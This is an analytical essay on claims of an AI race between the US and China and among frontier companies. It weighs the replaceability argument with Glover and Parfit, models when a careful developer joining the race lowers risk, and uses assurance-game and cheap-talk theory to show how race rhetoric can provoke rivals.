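A chief executive may sincerely worry about Beijing and still be wrong about what Beijing is doing. Colleagues who know that the worry is sincere may also examine it less carefully than they would a sales pitch.

The critics have interests of their own. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded institutions that shaped Biden's chip controls and has close links to Anthropic. Chinese state media also suspect the motives of Americans who want to slow AI development. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes experts who think both camps in Washington aim to contain China.

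### Companies that have backed costly rules

Defenders of the industry can point out that companies haven't always used the China argument to avoid regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) lists 27 patterns by which companies gain influence over the rules that govern them, but some companies have asked for rules that cost them money, citing competition with China as the reason.

Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, disagreed with Amodei at the Axios event about sales to China, but said her company's most advanced chips "should be export controlled". In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies with majority Chinese ownership, which an executive told the Financial Times would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That November, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later Amodei was still publicly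 attacking chip sales to China, at some risk to his relations with a company that supplied Anthropic with both chips and money. OpenAI reportedly supported the executive order that Trump shelved in May 2026, even though OpenAI's president had helped found a super PAC that warns of Chinese superiority.

Companies in the same race therefore disagree about what it requires. That counts equally against the idea that competition forces all of them to oppose oversight and the idea that every race claim is a pretext for opposing it. A statement against a company's interest also deserves more weight than one in its favour. If a chipmaker would endorse controls 30% of the time when they were needed and 5% of the time when they weren't, its endorsement should raise a listener's confidence that controls are needed from 50% to 86%.

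It is hard to find statements that truly go against a company's interest. Su depends on the government for export licences, so could hardly have told Washington to abolish the system. A licensing agency of the kind that Altman proposed in 2023 would burden a start-up with ten employees far more than OpenAI. Chip controls lost Anthropic some customers but hurt its Chinese competitors much more. A company's interest depends on its position relative to its rivals after a rule takes effect, so the strongest evidence of sincerity would be support for a rule that slowed the company down more than its American competitors. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies comes closest among these cases, because Anthropic gave up the revenue without waiting for a law to make others do the same.

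## Whether a true race claim would excuse taking part

Suppose that a race claim survives every check so far. The rival is racing and would carry on if the speaker stopped, and the speaker sincerely believes this. That still doesn't settle whether the speaker should race too, because "they will do it anyway" is a prediction, and the step from there to "so we may do it" requires a moral judgement. A thief may be right that someone else would steal an unlocked car before morning, but that doesn't excuse the theft.

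People usually get from the prediction to the judgement through the replaceability argument. For an AI developer it runs like this:

1. Someone will build dangerously powerful AI whether or not we take part.
2. If we stay out, another developer will take our place.
3. That developer will be no more careful than we are, and probably less.
4. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.
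5. So it isn't wrong for us to take part, and if we are more careful than our replacement, it is right.

A true race claim supports the first step and part of the second. It is not evidence about which developer is more careful. The fourth step is a theory of ethics that many people reject.

### Glover's weapons scientist

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that his country would do better without such research, but points out, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover saw that the same argument would excuse working as a hired killer or a police torturer, since somebody else is always willing to do those jobs.

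Most people don't take the excuse seriously in those cases. But Glover thought it was hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he did. He rejected the popular reply "What if everyone did that?" because the answer depends on how one describes the act. If all biologists took weapons jobs only when an equally good replacement was waiting, the amount of weapons research would stay the same. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can lead to disaster. A state in a nuclear stand-off might decide that everyone ought to disarm, then disarm alone and be destroyed.

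Glover preferred to look for side effects. Someone who turns down the weapons job can do useful research instead. A refusal on principle may make the work slightly less respectable among colleagues, and the person who refused can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. A scientist who takes the job and secretly works as slowly as possible has to deceive his employer every day, and Glover doubted that people can confine such a habit to one part of their lives. Some side effects also reinforce themselves, in what he called spirals. A small party that loses votes looks like a lost cause and then loses more. One researcher's resignation could start a spiral if colleagues were already thinking of leaving.

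Glover also answered people who say their own part is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of 100 beans. A week later, feeling guilty, they return, and each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so every bandit feels innocent, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover held that each bandit is still responsible for his share of the harm, which comes to one lunch. An engineer who makes an AI company 1% faster is in a similar position if the danger rises gradually with speed. But the example doesn't show that the engineer is responsible if a replacement would add the same 1%.

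A principle in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) does apply to that engineer. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, neither can use the other's bullet as an excuse. Two AI companies that each carry on because the other will are in much the same position. The principle explains why both deserve blame, but it is less helpful to one company deciding what to do, since stopping alone might save nobody.

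Fairness matters more once some developers have started to hold back. Glover saw nothing unfair in skipping an election that one's party is sure to win, because doing so puts no extra burden on other voters. *Making No Difference* (2021), a Pomona College course handout, points out that people who care about fairness think not doing one's part is bad even if it burdens nobody. In AI, the fairness objection wouldn't depend on that view, because a company that kept racing while its rivals held back would gain at their expense.

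Some people would refuse the weapons job whatever the consequences. Glover called this attitude the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objected that people who act on it avoid doing wrong themselves while others probably suffer as a result.

Being fully replaceable is an odd reason to stay in a job, because someone whose presence makes no difference does no harm by leaving. People who work at an AI company to make AI safer must believe, contrary to what the weapons scientist said, that they would be hard to replace. A company that joins the race because it is more careful than the others must believe the same about itself, so it has to show that its presence improves the outcome.

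### A break-even point for a careful developer

Suppose that if a careful developer stays out of the race, a careless one will build the first superintelligence, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. Suppose also that if the careful developer joins, it has an even chance of finishing first, and its system would carry a 20% chance of catastrophe. Joining would then lower the overall risk from 30% to 25%.

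But a new competitor also publishes ideas, attracts investors and makes the others hurry. Superintelligence then arrives sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it. Suppose each lost year adds 4 points to the risk, whoever finishes first.

| Careful developer's choice | Risk if the careless developer is first | Risk if the careful developer is first | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 30% | – | 30% |
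| Joins, AI arrives no sooner | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Joins, AI arrives 1 year sooner | 34% | 24% | 29% |
| Joins, AI arrives 15 months sooner | 35% | 25% | 30% |
| Joins, AI arrives 2 years sooner | 38% | 28% | 33% |

The break-even point is 15 months. In general, joining lowers the risk only if s × c is greater than k × d, where s is the careful developer's chance of finishing first, c is how much safer its system would be, k is the risk that each lost year adds, and d is the number of years lost. A developer can therefore be more careful than its rivals, as it claims, and still make a catastrophe more likely by joining.

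The break-even point also depends on how the careful developer affects its careless rival. If the careful developer's example led the rival to make its system 4 points safer, the break-even point would rise to 21 months. If competition led the rival to skip tests and made its system 4 points more dangerous, the break-even point would fall to nine months.

These figures cover only the risk from the first system. If the second could also be catastrophic, independent risks of 30% and 20% would give a 44% chance of at least one catastrophe, even if nobody had sped up. Joining would then help only if the careful developer's AI could stop the other developer's AI from doing harm.

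### Anthropic and the race to the top

Anthropic defends its place at the frontier mostly by pointing to its effect on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive calls this effect a "Race to the Top". By this he means that a company shows a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes other companies to copy it. He says he doesn't mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Many recruits join Anthropic because they like a practice of this kind. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he writes that after a few such messages those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Rivals can also use the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

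Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to pull others upward, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this tension imperfectly but that its record supports the strategy, since it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These sacrifices are good evidence that the company means what it says, but they don't show that the industry is safer than it would have been without Anthropic. That also depends on how much sooner the company's work brings powerful AI. The recruiting story is Amodei's own, and he doesn't say how many practices have spread this way or how much safer they made anyone's models.

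Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing other companies into both. He thinks this is a bad bargain because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He also notes that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei says the same in a footnote, though he thinks the effect is weaker. If they are right, Anthropic can count only the extra good influence that comes from being first as a reason to lead, and has to weigh it against the extra acceleration.

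Anthropic used to be warier of leading. Amodei once said on a podcast that "we shouldn't be racing ahead", as quoted by the forum user rahulxyz (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in the summer of 2026, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with real sacrifices, including delaying its next big training run, but thinks it has accelerated the race by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google and by giving Chinese companies better models to distil.

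Zarkesh also sees a problem in how Anthropic judges its rivals. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, so a more favorable view of OpenAI would make Anthropic's speed harder to defend. In the break-even example, this casts doubt on the estimate of c, the difference in safety between the two systems. If the careful developer expected its system to be only 5 points safer than the rival's, the break-even point would drop from 15 months to seven and a half. Every company has a motive to overestimate that difference, but at most one can be the most careful.

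Amodei believes that safe AI is possible, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The replaceability argument alone would give him no reason to stop, since others would go on building. So he seems to accept that there are things Anthropic shouldn't do even if someone else will. But his promise to stop is much weaker than the pledge the company dropped in February, because it applies only if Anthropic decides that safe AI is impossible.

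### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a large model. In his announcement, reproduced in Revkin's *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026), he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead companies to cut corners. He also sensed "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before he would have received any of its shares, though he still held some in OpenAI.

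Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, confirmed much of what Coxon had said about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* called the situation a trap because nobody thinks they can stop alone.

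Hubinger's admission weakens part of the case for staying in the race. If Anthropic doesn't know how to align a superintelligence, the one it builds may be hardly any safer than a rival's, and c may be close to zero. He could reply that researchers who can study the most advanced models are the most likely to work out how, which is a reason for him to keep his job.

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, asked researchers like Hubinger to leave their companies. In *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), he granted that there are "real reasons to continue", chiefly the information and resources that insiders have. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, and he rejected each American company's belief that only it would use the technology morally. He recalled his own "motivated reasoning" when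 he played down the risks so he could keep doing work he loved. Bengio has an interest in the matter too, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI by other methods, and he tells readers of his letter that LawZero needs people like them.

#### The reply that worse people would take over

The writer Scott Alexander made the best-known case for staying. He used the name SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness") for the view that careful companies must stop and careful employees must quit, whatever happens next. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander says he would prefer a pause by everyone or, failing that, by the most careful companies. If they can't agree on one, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He considers war evil but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He dislikes Twitter but stays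 on it because otherwise "bad people would dominate the public square".

The blogger Nicholas Decker applies this to companies in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). He argues, much as Anthropic does in its policy, that if the leading companies paused, companies that take greater risks would catch up. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

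Pace answers Alexander with cases in which the newcomer builds the same dangerous thing as the villain. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens raises its own army to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. Alexander and Pace choose different comparisons because they disagree about whether a careful company's work is itself an attack on everyone else. A stronger Ukrainian army protects Ukraine without endangering humanity, but by Hubinger's account, an AI company can't claim the same about superintelligence.

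Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sees little difference in practice between Alexander's fallback plan and openly nationalist calls to win the race. He writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that both amount to "we are the good guys, and so we should accelerate". Mowshowitz (2026) is more sympathetic in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He agrees that a global pause probably won't happen and that people should prepare for a world without one, but he expects that reasonable calls to stop will help even in that world.

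The warning about worse replacements is more convincing for some jobs than for others. If a pretraining researcher quits, the company can hire another skilled one and the model will come out much the same, so it matters little whether a careful person holds the job. The values of the people who decide what counts as safe probably matter more. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). A less thoughtful person in that job could do damage. Alexander therefore has a point when he objects to telling everyone to quit, whatever their role.

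Resignations can also have larger effects than Glover expected. He thought that a refusal by someone like Bertrand Russell might matter enormously, but that most scientists attract too little attention. Coxon was hardly famous, yet his post had over 115 million views by the next day, and within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", according to Fortune (2026). Four earlier episodes had drawn a weaker political response, so the next person to resign can't count on the same attention. Coxon also had support from Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who were still researchers at Anthropic. Because they backed his account of the danger, it was much harder to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee.

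A company has more choices than racing or giving up. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody follows. The company might lose a lead of several months, which could be serious in a close race. But it would find out whether its rivals would carry on regardless, as the replaceability argument assumes.

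### Risk to people who did not agree

A company with a good excuse for joining the race can answer critics by saying that the world would have been no safer without it. But permission to endanger people would still have to come from those people, or from someone entitled to decide for them. In the break-even example, a careful developer that brings AI forward by one year lowers the average risk from 30% to 29%, so it can truthfully say that it has made everyone slightly safer. If it finishes first, it will also have exposed them to a 24% chance of catastrophe without their permission.

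Glover discusses Bernard Williams's example of a visitor to a South American town who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. If the visitor shoots one himself, the soldiers will free the rest. Glover thinks he should do it. In Williams's original version, the captives beg him to accept, so the people at risk have made their wishes clear. No public has begged an AI company to build superintelligence before a worse company does. Joe Benton wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that the companies are "on track to impose an unprecedented level of risk on society". Bengio told the UN Security Council that none of its members would choose such a threat (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*).

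A defender of the companies could answer that no society waits for unanimous consent. Governments allow airports and nuclear power stations near people who object to them. Delay also harms people without their consent. Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, went into AI because he thought it would speed up the search for treatments.

This is a fair answer to anyone who demands unanimous agreement. But a public authority licenses a power station, inspects it and can shut it down, so the comparison supports licensing AI development more than leaving the decision to a company. Amodei's proposed legislation, which includes outside audits and limits on speed, would give public authorities some of that power. Until a legislature passes something similar, a company that builds superintelligence is making the choice for everyone else.

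A company that takes risks only because its rivals would take worse ones loses that excuse if they agree to stop. If it needs to be at the frontier only to influence its rivals, it has a reason to keep up with them but not to pull ahead.

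## How talk about a race can change what rivals do

A developer that excuses its speed by pointing to its rivals treats their plans as fixed, but its own statements can change those plans. In an assurance game, each side decides what to do by guessing what the other will do, partly from the other's public statements. A developer that keeps saying a rival will never stop can help make that true, because the rival may conclude that the developer won't stop either.

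### How a false claim comes true

In the assurance game described earlier, each side gets 4 if both pace and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 3 and one that paces alone gets 0. A side should pace only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Suppose China puts the chance that the United States will pace at 75%. Pacing then has an expected value of 3 for China and racing 2.75, so China plans to pace. American officials then spend several months saying that the Chinese will not stop and so America cannot. If that lowers China's estimate to 60%, the expected value of pacing falls to 2.4 and that of racing to 2.6, so China races. The United States then does best to race too, and each side gets 2 instead of 4. The officials will think they were right about China, although it had planned to pace before they spoke.

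If a country thinks there is a 75% chance that its rival will pace, it should lower that estimate to 60% when the rival makes a statement that is twice as likely to come from a country that will race as from one that will pace. The same statement would lower an estimate of 95% only to about 90%, still well above the threshold. A country that began at 50% would have been racing anyway. Race talk therefore does the most damage when trust is only just above the threshold.

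"They will not stop, so we cannot" combines a prediction with a decision. The rival learns little from the prediction, because it knows its own plans better than the speaker does, but it does learn that the speaker's side has decided to race. Even a speaker who states only the prediction reveals the decision, because in an assurance game anyone who expects the other side to race will race too. Bessent said "We can't pause" before saying that the Chinese wouldn't, but Beijing would have learned what Washington intended from the second statement alone.

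*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes the same effect in the stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. If one hunter says he doubts the others, they begin to fear that he will leave, even if he wants the stag as much as they do. That fear makes them more likely to leave, which gives him a better reason to leave too.

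### When talk makes no difference

The same fall in trust has no effect in the other two games from the payoff table. In the table below, p is the rival's estimate of the chance that the speaker will pace.

| Game | Pacing, p = 75% | Racing, p = 75% | Pacing, p = 60% | Racing, p = 60% | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game | 3.0 | 2.75 | 2.4 | 2.6 | Switches to racing |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.0 | 4.25 | 2.4 | 3.8 | Races both times |
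| Harmony game | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 | Paces both times |

Critics who blame race rhetoric for the race therefore assume that the rival would have paced if it had trusted the other side. If the rival is in a prisoner's dilemma, it would have raced anyway, and the rhetoric did no harm of this kind. An official who defends a belligerent speech by saying that words don't matter assumes instead that the game is one of the two in which trust would not lead the rival to pace.

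Talk can still affect what rivals do in a prisoner's dilemma if the game repeats. Jervis points out that when two sides expect to keep playing indefinitely, racing is no longer the only sensible choice, and each side's expectations of the other matter again. AI developers choose their speed repeatedly, so this may well describe them. Talk can also change which game people think they are in. A leader who comes to believe that the winner will rule the world may value racing alone at 5 instead of 3, which turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma even if the leader trusts rivals as much as before.

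### Why a threat to race is easier to believe than a promise to pace

Even if talk can destroy trust, it may not be able to restore it. The game theorist Robert Aumann (1990) gave a reason to think so in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*. A side that means to pace wants its rival to pace, so it will promise to pace. It will make the same promise if it secretly means to race, because it gets 3 instead of 2 when its rival paces. The rival hears the same promise in both cases, so it learns nothing about what the other side will do.

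The economists Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, turn this into two tests for a message that costs nothing to send. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if only a speaker who was telling the truth would want the listener to believe it. If a rival believes the message "We will pace", it will pace too, and the speaker then gets 4 from pacing and only 3 from racing, so the message passes the first test. It fails the second for the reason Aumann gave.

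"We will race" also passes the first test. If a rival believes the statement, it will race too, and the speaker then gets 2 from racing and 0 from pacing. But no side gains by convincing its rival of this, because every side does better when its rival paces. A side that planned to pace would therefore have no reason to say it would race, so a rival can treat the statement as an admission. The best reason to doubt it is that the speaker may be addressing someone else, such as a legislature deciding whether to pay for data centres.

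People trust promises more than Aumann's argument implies they should. In *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, Charness (1998) had students in Barcelona play three versions of an assurance game for money, one of which had the same two-thirds threshold as the example above. Without messages, they made the cooperative choice 35% of the time. In other sessions, one student in each pair wrote to the other before playing to say what they intended to do. Nearly all the messages promised cooperation, and after such a promise, 94% of both senders and receivers cooperated.

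Charness also ran a prisoner's dilemma with messages. In 80% of cases, senders promised to cooperate, but 90% of all choices were to defect. So honesty alone didn't make students keep their word. A promise worked when the sender would benefit from keeping it if the other student believed it.

Promises also lost most of their effect in an assurance game when the sender had to choose an action before writing the message. Cooperation after a cooperative message fell to 52%, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. In *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton found a weaker effect in a similar game even when players wrote their messages before choosing. Charness reports that both players in that game sent messages and 81% of the messages promised cooperation, but only 42% of choices were cooperative, compared with 19% when nobody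 could send a message.

AI developers who promise to limit their pace are often like the senders who had already acted. They have bought chips and ordered data centres long before they make the promise, and their rivals know it. The students also had no history of enmity and were playing for about ten dollars each, so Aumann's argument probably applies more strongly to governments. The committee that awarded him and Thomas Schelling the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics stated the general rule that a commitment will not win large concessions if it is easy to reverse.

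### How fear spreads, and how talk can stop it

Two countries can race even when each is almost certainly peaceful. Schelling imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and either may fire first.

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, modeled this reasoning. Two countries decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows how heavy a burden arming would be for itself, but not for the other. The burden can be political or moral as well as financial. Nearly every kind of country would most like neither side to arm, but would arm if it expected the other to. A few kinds would arm whatever the other did.

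Suppose a country loses 10 if it is unarmed against an armed rival and gains 0.4 if it alone is armed, before paying for the weapons. Its cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. A country with a cost below 0.4 always arms, and there is a 5% chance that a rival is one of these countries. A country with a cost of 0.8 would prefer that nobody armed, but a 5% risk of losing 10 is enough to make it arm too. If every country reasons this way, the chance that a rival will arm rises to 11%. That leads countries with slightly higher costs to arm as well, and as leaders repeat this reasoning, the chance climbs to 18%, 27%, 37%, 50%, 65%, 82% and finally 100%, before anyone has built a weapon.

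The spiral depends on uncertainty, so it can't start if everyone knows one side's true preferences. It also stops early if few enough countries can arm cheaply.

Baliga and Sjöström then let each country send a free message, either hawkish or dovish, before it decides whether to arm. Every country wants its rival unarmed, which gives it a reason to send the dovish message. Countries with a fairly low cost of arming send the hawkish one anyway, because they mostly want to match the other side and care more about learning its plans than about soothing it. The most peaceful countries send the dovish message sincerely, and the most aggressive send it to deceive.

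If both messages are hawkish, neither country arms, because each has shown that it is willing to match the other's restraint. If one is hawkish and the other dovish, both arm. If both are dovish, the result is usually peace, but occasionally one country has lied and arms alone. When countries that always arm are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls from certainty to almost zero.

This is a limited answer to Aumann, because Baliga and Sjöström show only that talk can work this way. In another equilibrium of the same model, nobody listens and both countries arm, and in a third they keep the peace only about half the time. The peaceful outcome also requires both sides to understand the hawkish message as an offer to match.

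The model can be used to defend race rhetoric, because someone who says "we will race if they do" may honestly intend to match what the rival does, and may be easier to deal with than someone who makes friendly promises. Baliga and Sjöström's example is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later reached successful arms control agreements with it. But race claims usually leave out the "if", and a rival that hears only that the speaker will race has no reason to think the speaker would match its restraint.

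### How an outsider can start a conflict

Many race claims come from people who neither command an army nor run a country. Baliga and Sjöström add such a person in a later model, from *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012). Leaders A and B each choose a hawkish or dovish action, and neither knows how averse the other is to aggression. An extremist in A's country knows A's true preferences and can make one public statement. He wants A to be aggressive and B to be peaceful, and everyone knows this.

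Such an extremist can influence both leaders, even though A learns nothing from him and B knows his bias. He speaks up only when A is a "weak moderate", a leader who would have chosen peace but will turn hawkish if B seems likely to. B understands this and expects A to turn hawkish, so B almost always does the same. A expects that and turns hawkish as well. The extremist's message affects A only because B also hears it.

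The extremist does harm even when he says nothing, because B then concludes that A isn't a weak moderate. Weak moderates would have chosen peace if nobody had interfered, so ruling them out makes B more suspicious than if there had been no extremist. Every type of leader on both sides ends up worse off, including the most hawkish leaders in the extremist's own country.

The two leaders can't easily agree to ignore him. Each would ask the other to stay calm no matter what he planned to do himself, so the request has the same weakness as a promise to pace. A leader who doesn't react may also look weak to voters. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because he failed to deal effectively with the Iranian hostage crisis.

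An investor or chief executive who warns Washington about China resembles this extremist in some ways. Everybody knows which policy he favours, and he may know more than Beijing does about what the president will tolerate. But the extremist in the main model knows exactly how his own leader will react, which few executives do. An extremist who doesn't know may alarm the rival without influencing his own government. Baliga and Sjöström find that an extremist with this uncertainty is more likely to gain from provocation when tension is already high.

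The result also requires that aggression on one side makes aggression more attractive to the other. If aggression makes the other side back down instead, the hawkish extremist has no influence. Baliga and Sjöström cite studies of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict suggesting that the two sides of a conflict can respond differently. In these studies, Palestinian violence led to more Israeli violence, but Israeli violence either had no effect on Palestinian violence or possibly deterred it.

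Defenders of race talk can hope that it will deter rivals. If China became convinced that the United States would race and win, it might give up and negotiate. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, thinks many people who promote the competition with China believe something like this. They would be right if a country that expected to lose preferred to save its money. But they also claim that the loser will be permanently at the winner's mercy, and a country that believed this would keep racing because giving up would be too dangerous.

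### Other routes from talk to racing

Race talk can also bring about a race without changing the rival's estimate of what the speaker will do.

Talk about a race can change what rivals do through the security dilemma, which Jervis studied. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could raid any country with a coast. The problem is unusually strong with AI, since a model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own systems or break into someone else's. An observer can't tell from the model or the data centre alone which use its owner intends, so they judge partly by what the owner says. An American plan that promises "global dominance" encourages the more alarming interpretation. So does Mark Zuckerberg's call in August 2026, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, for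 steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A country that can survive being cheated can wait and see, but one that can't will act on the first sign of danger. Before the hydrogen bomb was built, American scientists and officials disagreed about whether the United States could survive a Soviet lead. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

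Warnings that the loser of the AI race will lose everything have the same effect on anyone who believes them, including the rival. Werner writes that although the warnings are meant for Washington, China "is an audience too". If a side that paces alone gets −2 instead of 0, pacing is worth 6p − 2, and the chance of American restraint above which the rival does better by pacing rises from 67% to 80%. A rival that still put that chance at 75% would now race.

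A promised prize also attracts new competitors, and investors who will expect the companies they fund to race. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite had already found 72 projects to build general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Each extra competitor makes restraint harder, even if all of them are fairly trustworthy. Suppose one racer is enough to spoil a joint slowdown, and a developer thinks each rival is 90% likely to pace. With one rival, the developer should pace. With four rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them pace is only 66%, just below the threshold for pacing.

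Race talk can weaken the people who argue for caution in the rival country. The Chinese conference participant gave an example, saying that the Action Plan's first line had made things harder for advocates of guardrails. Baliga and Sjöström's point about looking weak might explain how this happens. Suppose that after a hostile American statement a Chinese leader gains half a point of political credit for racing, whatever the United States does. The threshold for pacing rises to 83%. An adviser who wants to pace must now show that the Americans are more trustworthy than before, even though they have begun to sound less trustworthy.

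The last route is the hardest to observe because it stops people from trying to reach an agreement. Jervis found an example in a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did. If those were the only possible outcomes, Britain would do best to build. The author never mentioned a fourth, in which neither country built a line and both saved the money.

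Saying "They will not stop" removes the same option from the discussion. In the payoff table, it deletes the outcome worth 4 to each side and leaves racing as the best remaining choice. Abiri argues that the logic of a race has reduced international coordination on AI to non-binding declarations of principle. That is difficult to prove, since governments might have preferred weak declarations anyway. But the belief that rivals will not stop is also hard to correct. If nobody proposes a serious agreement because everyone thinks it hopeless, the lack of agreements will seem to confirm that belief.

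### Whether rivals listen to speeches or watch spending and chips

A practical objection is that governments set policy by looking at each other's budgets, chip purchases and export rules, which are expensive to fake, rather than by reading speeches. The political scientist Slantchev (2004) explains why military mobilisation is so informative. A state has to pay for it whatever happens, and it improves the state's chances if war comes, which makes fighting more attractive. A data centre is similar. Its owner can't get the money back by deciding not to race, and having the data centre makes racing more rewarding.

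Werner's own evidence partly supports the objection. The Chinese measures she lists are restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion fund for the Chinese chip industry, announced in May 2024. She presents them as retaliation for American trade and technology restrictions, which are actions rather than talk. The fund was also the third of its kind in a decade, and China might have created it without any provocation. Werner does describe what would follow if China's leaders accepted the American premise, but she doesn't show that they have accepted it.

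A rival may also discount what it hears. If Chinese analysts regard a speech as election talk, they might think it only 1.2 times as likely to come from a country that will race as from one that will pace. Their estimate would then fall from 75% to 71%, and they would still pace. It would take three such statements to push the estimate below the threshold, and three officials repeating the same slogan wouldn't count as three.

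Words matter more when actions are ambiguous, as they usually are in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they would count planes or missiles. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) uses a model of international crises to show that an adversary's statements can change how a state perceives the adversary's intentions, even when the adversary loses nothing by making them. States that come to see others as hostile often respond by arming or by changing their alliances.

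Speeches also help produce the spending. Werner argues that talk of competition with China is almost the only way to win bipartisan support in the US for large public investments. If she is right, a rival that ignored every speech and watched only the data centres would still be responding indirectly to race talk.

The Trump administration has spoken of dominance while loosening chip controls, which allows a rough test of whether Beijing responds to American rhetoric. If Beijing had responded only to the looser controls, it might have become less anxious to do without American suppliers, but its next Five-Year Plan put more emphasis on self-reliance. The rhetoric could explain this, but at least two other explanations fit equally well. Washington can withdraw an export licence as easily as it grants one, so the looser controls gave China little reason to change course, and Chinese planners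 wanted their own chip industry long before either the speeches or the controls.

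## Cases in which race claims may have produced racing

Game theory shows how talk could start a race, but not whether it ever has. Four questions help to judge a historical case:

1. Did the rival hear the claim?
2. Did the rival give it as a reason for acting?
3. Did the rival's conduct change afterwards?
4. Would the actions that came with the claim, such as new spending or export bans, have had the same effect without the words?

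A case is strong evidence if the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is no. It is partial evidence if the rival changed course but something else could explain the change, and weak evidence if nobody can show that the rival reacted. Few cases get a no on the fourth question, because governments that talk about a race usually start spending on one at about the same time.

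A country can also race on a false belief without making it true, if the supposed rival does not speed up in response. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) presents two American weapons programmes as warnings for AI developers, and the supposed rival sped up in response to only one of them.

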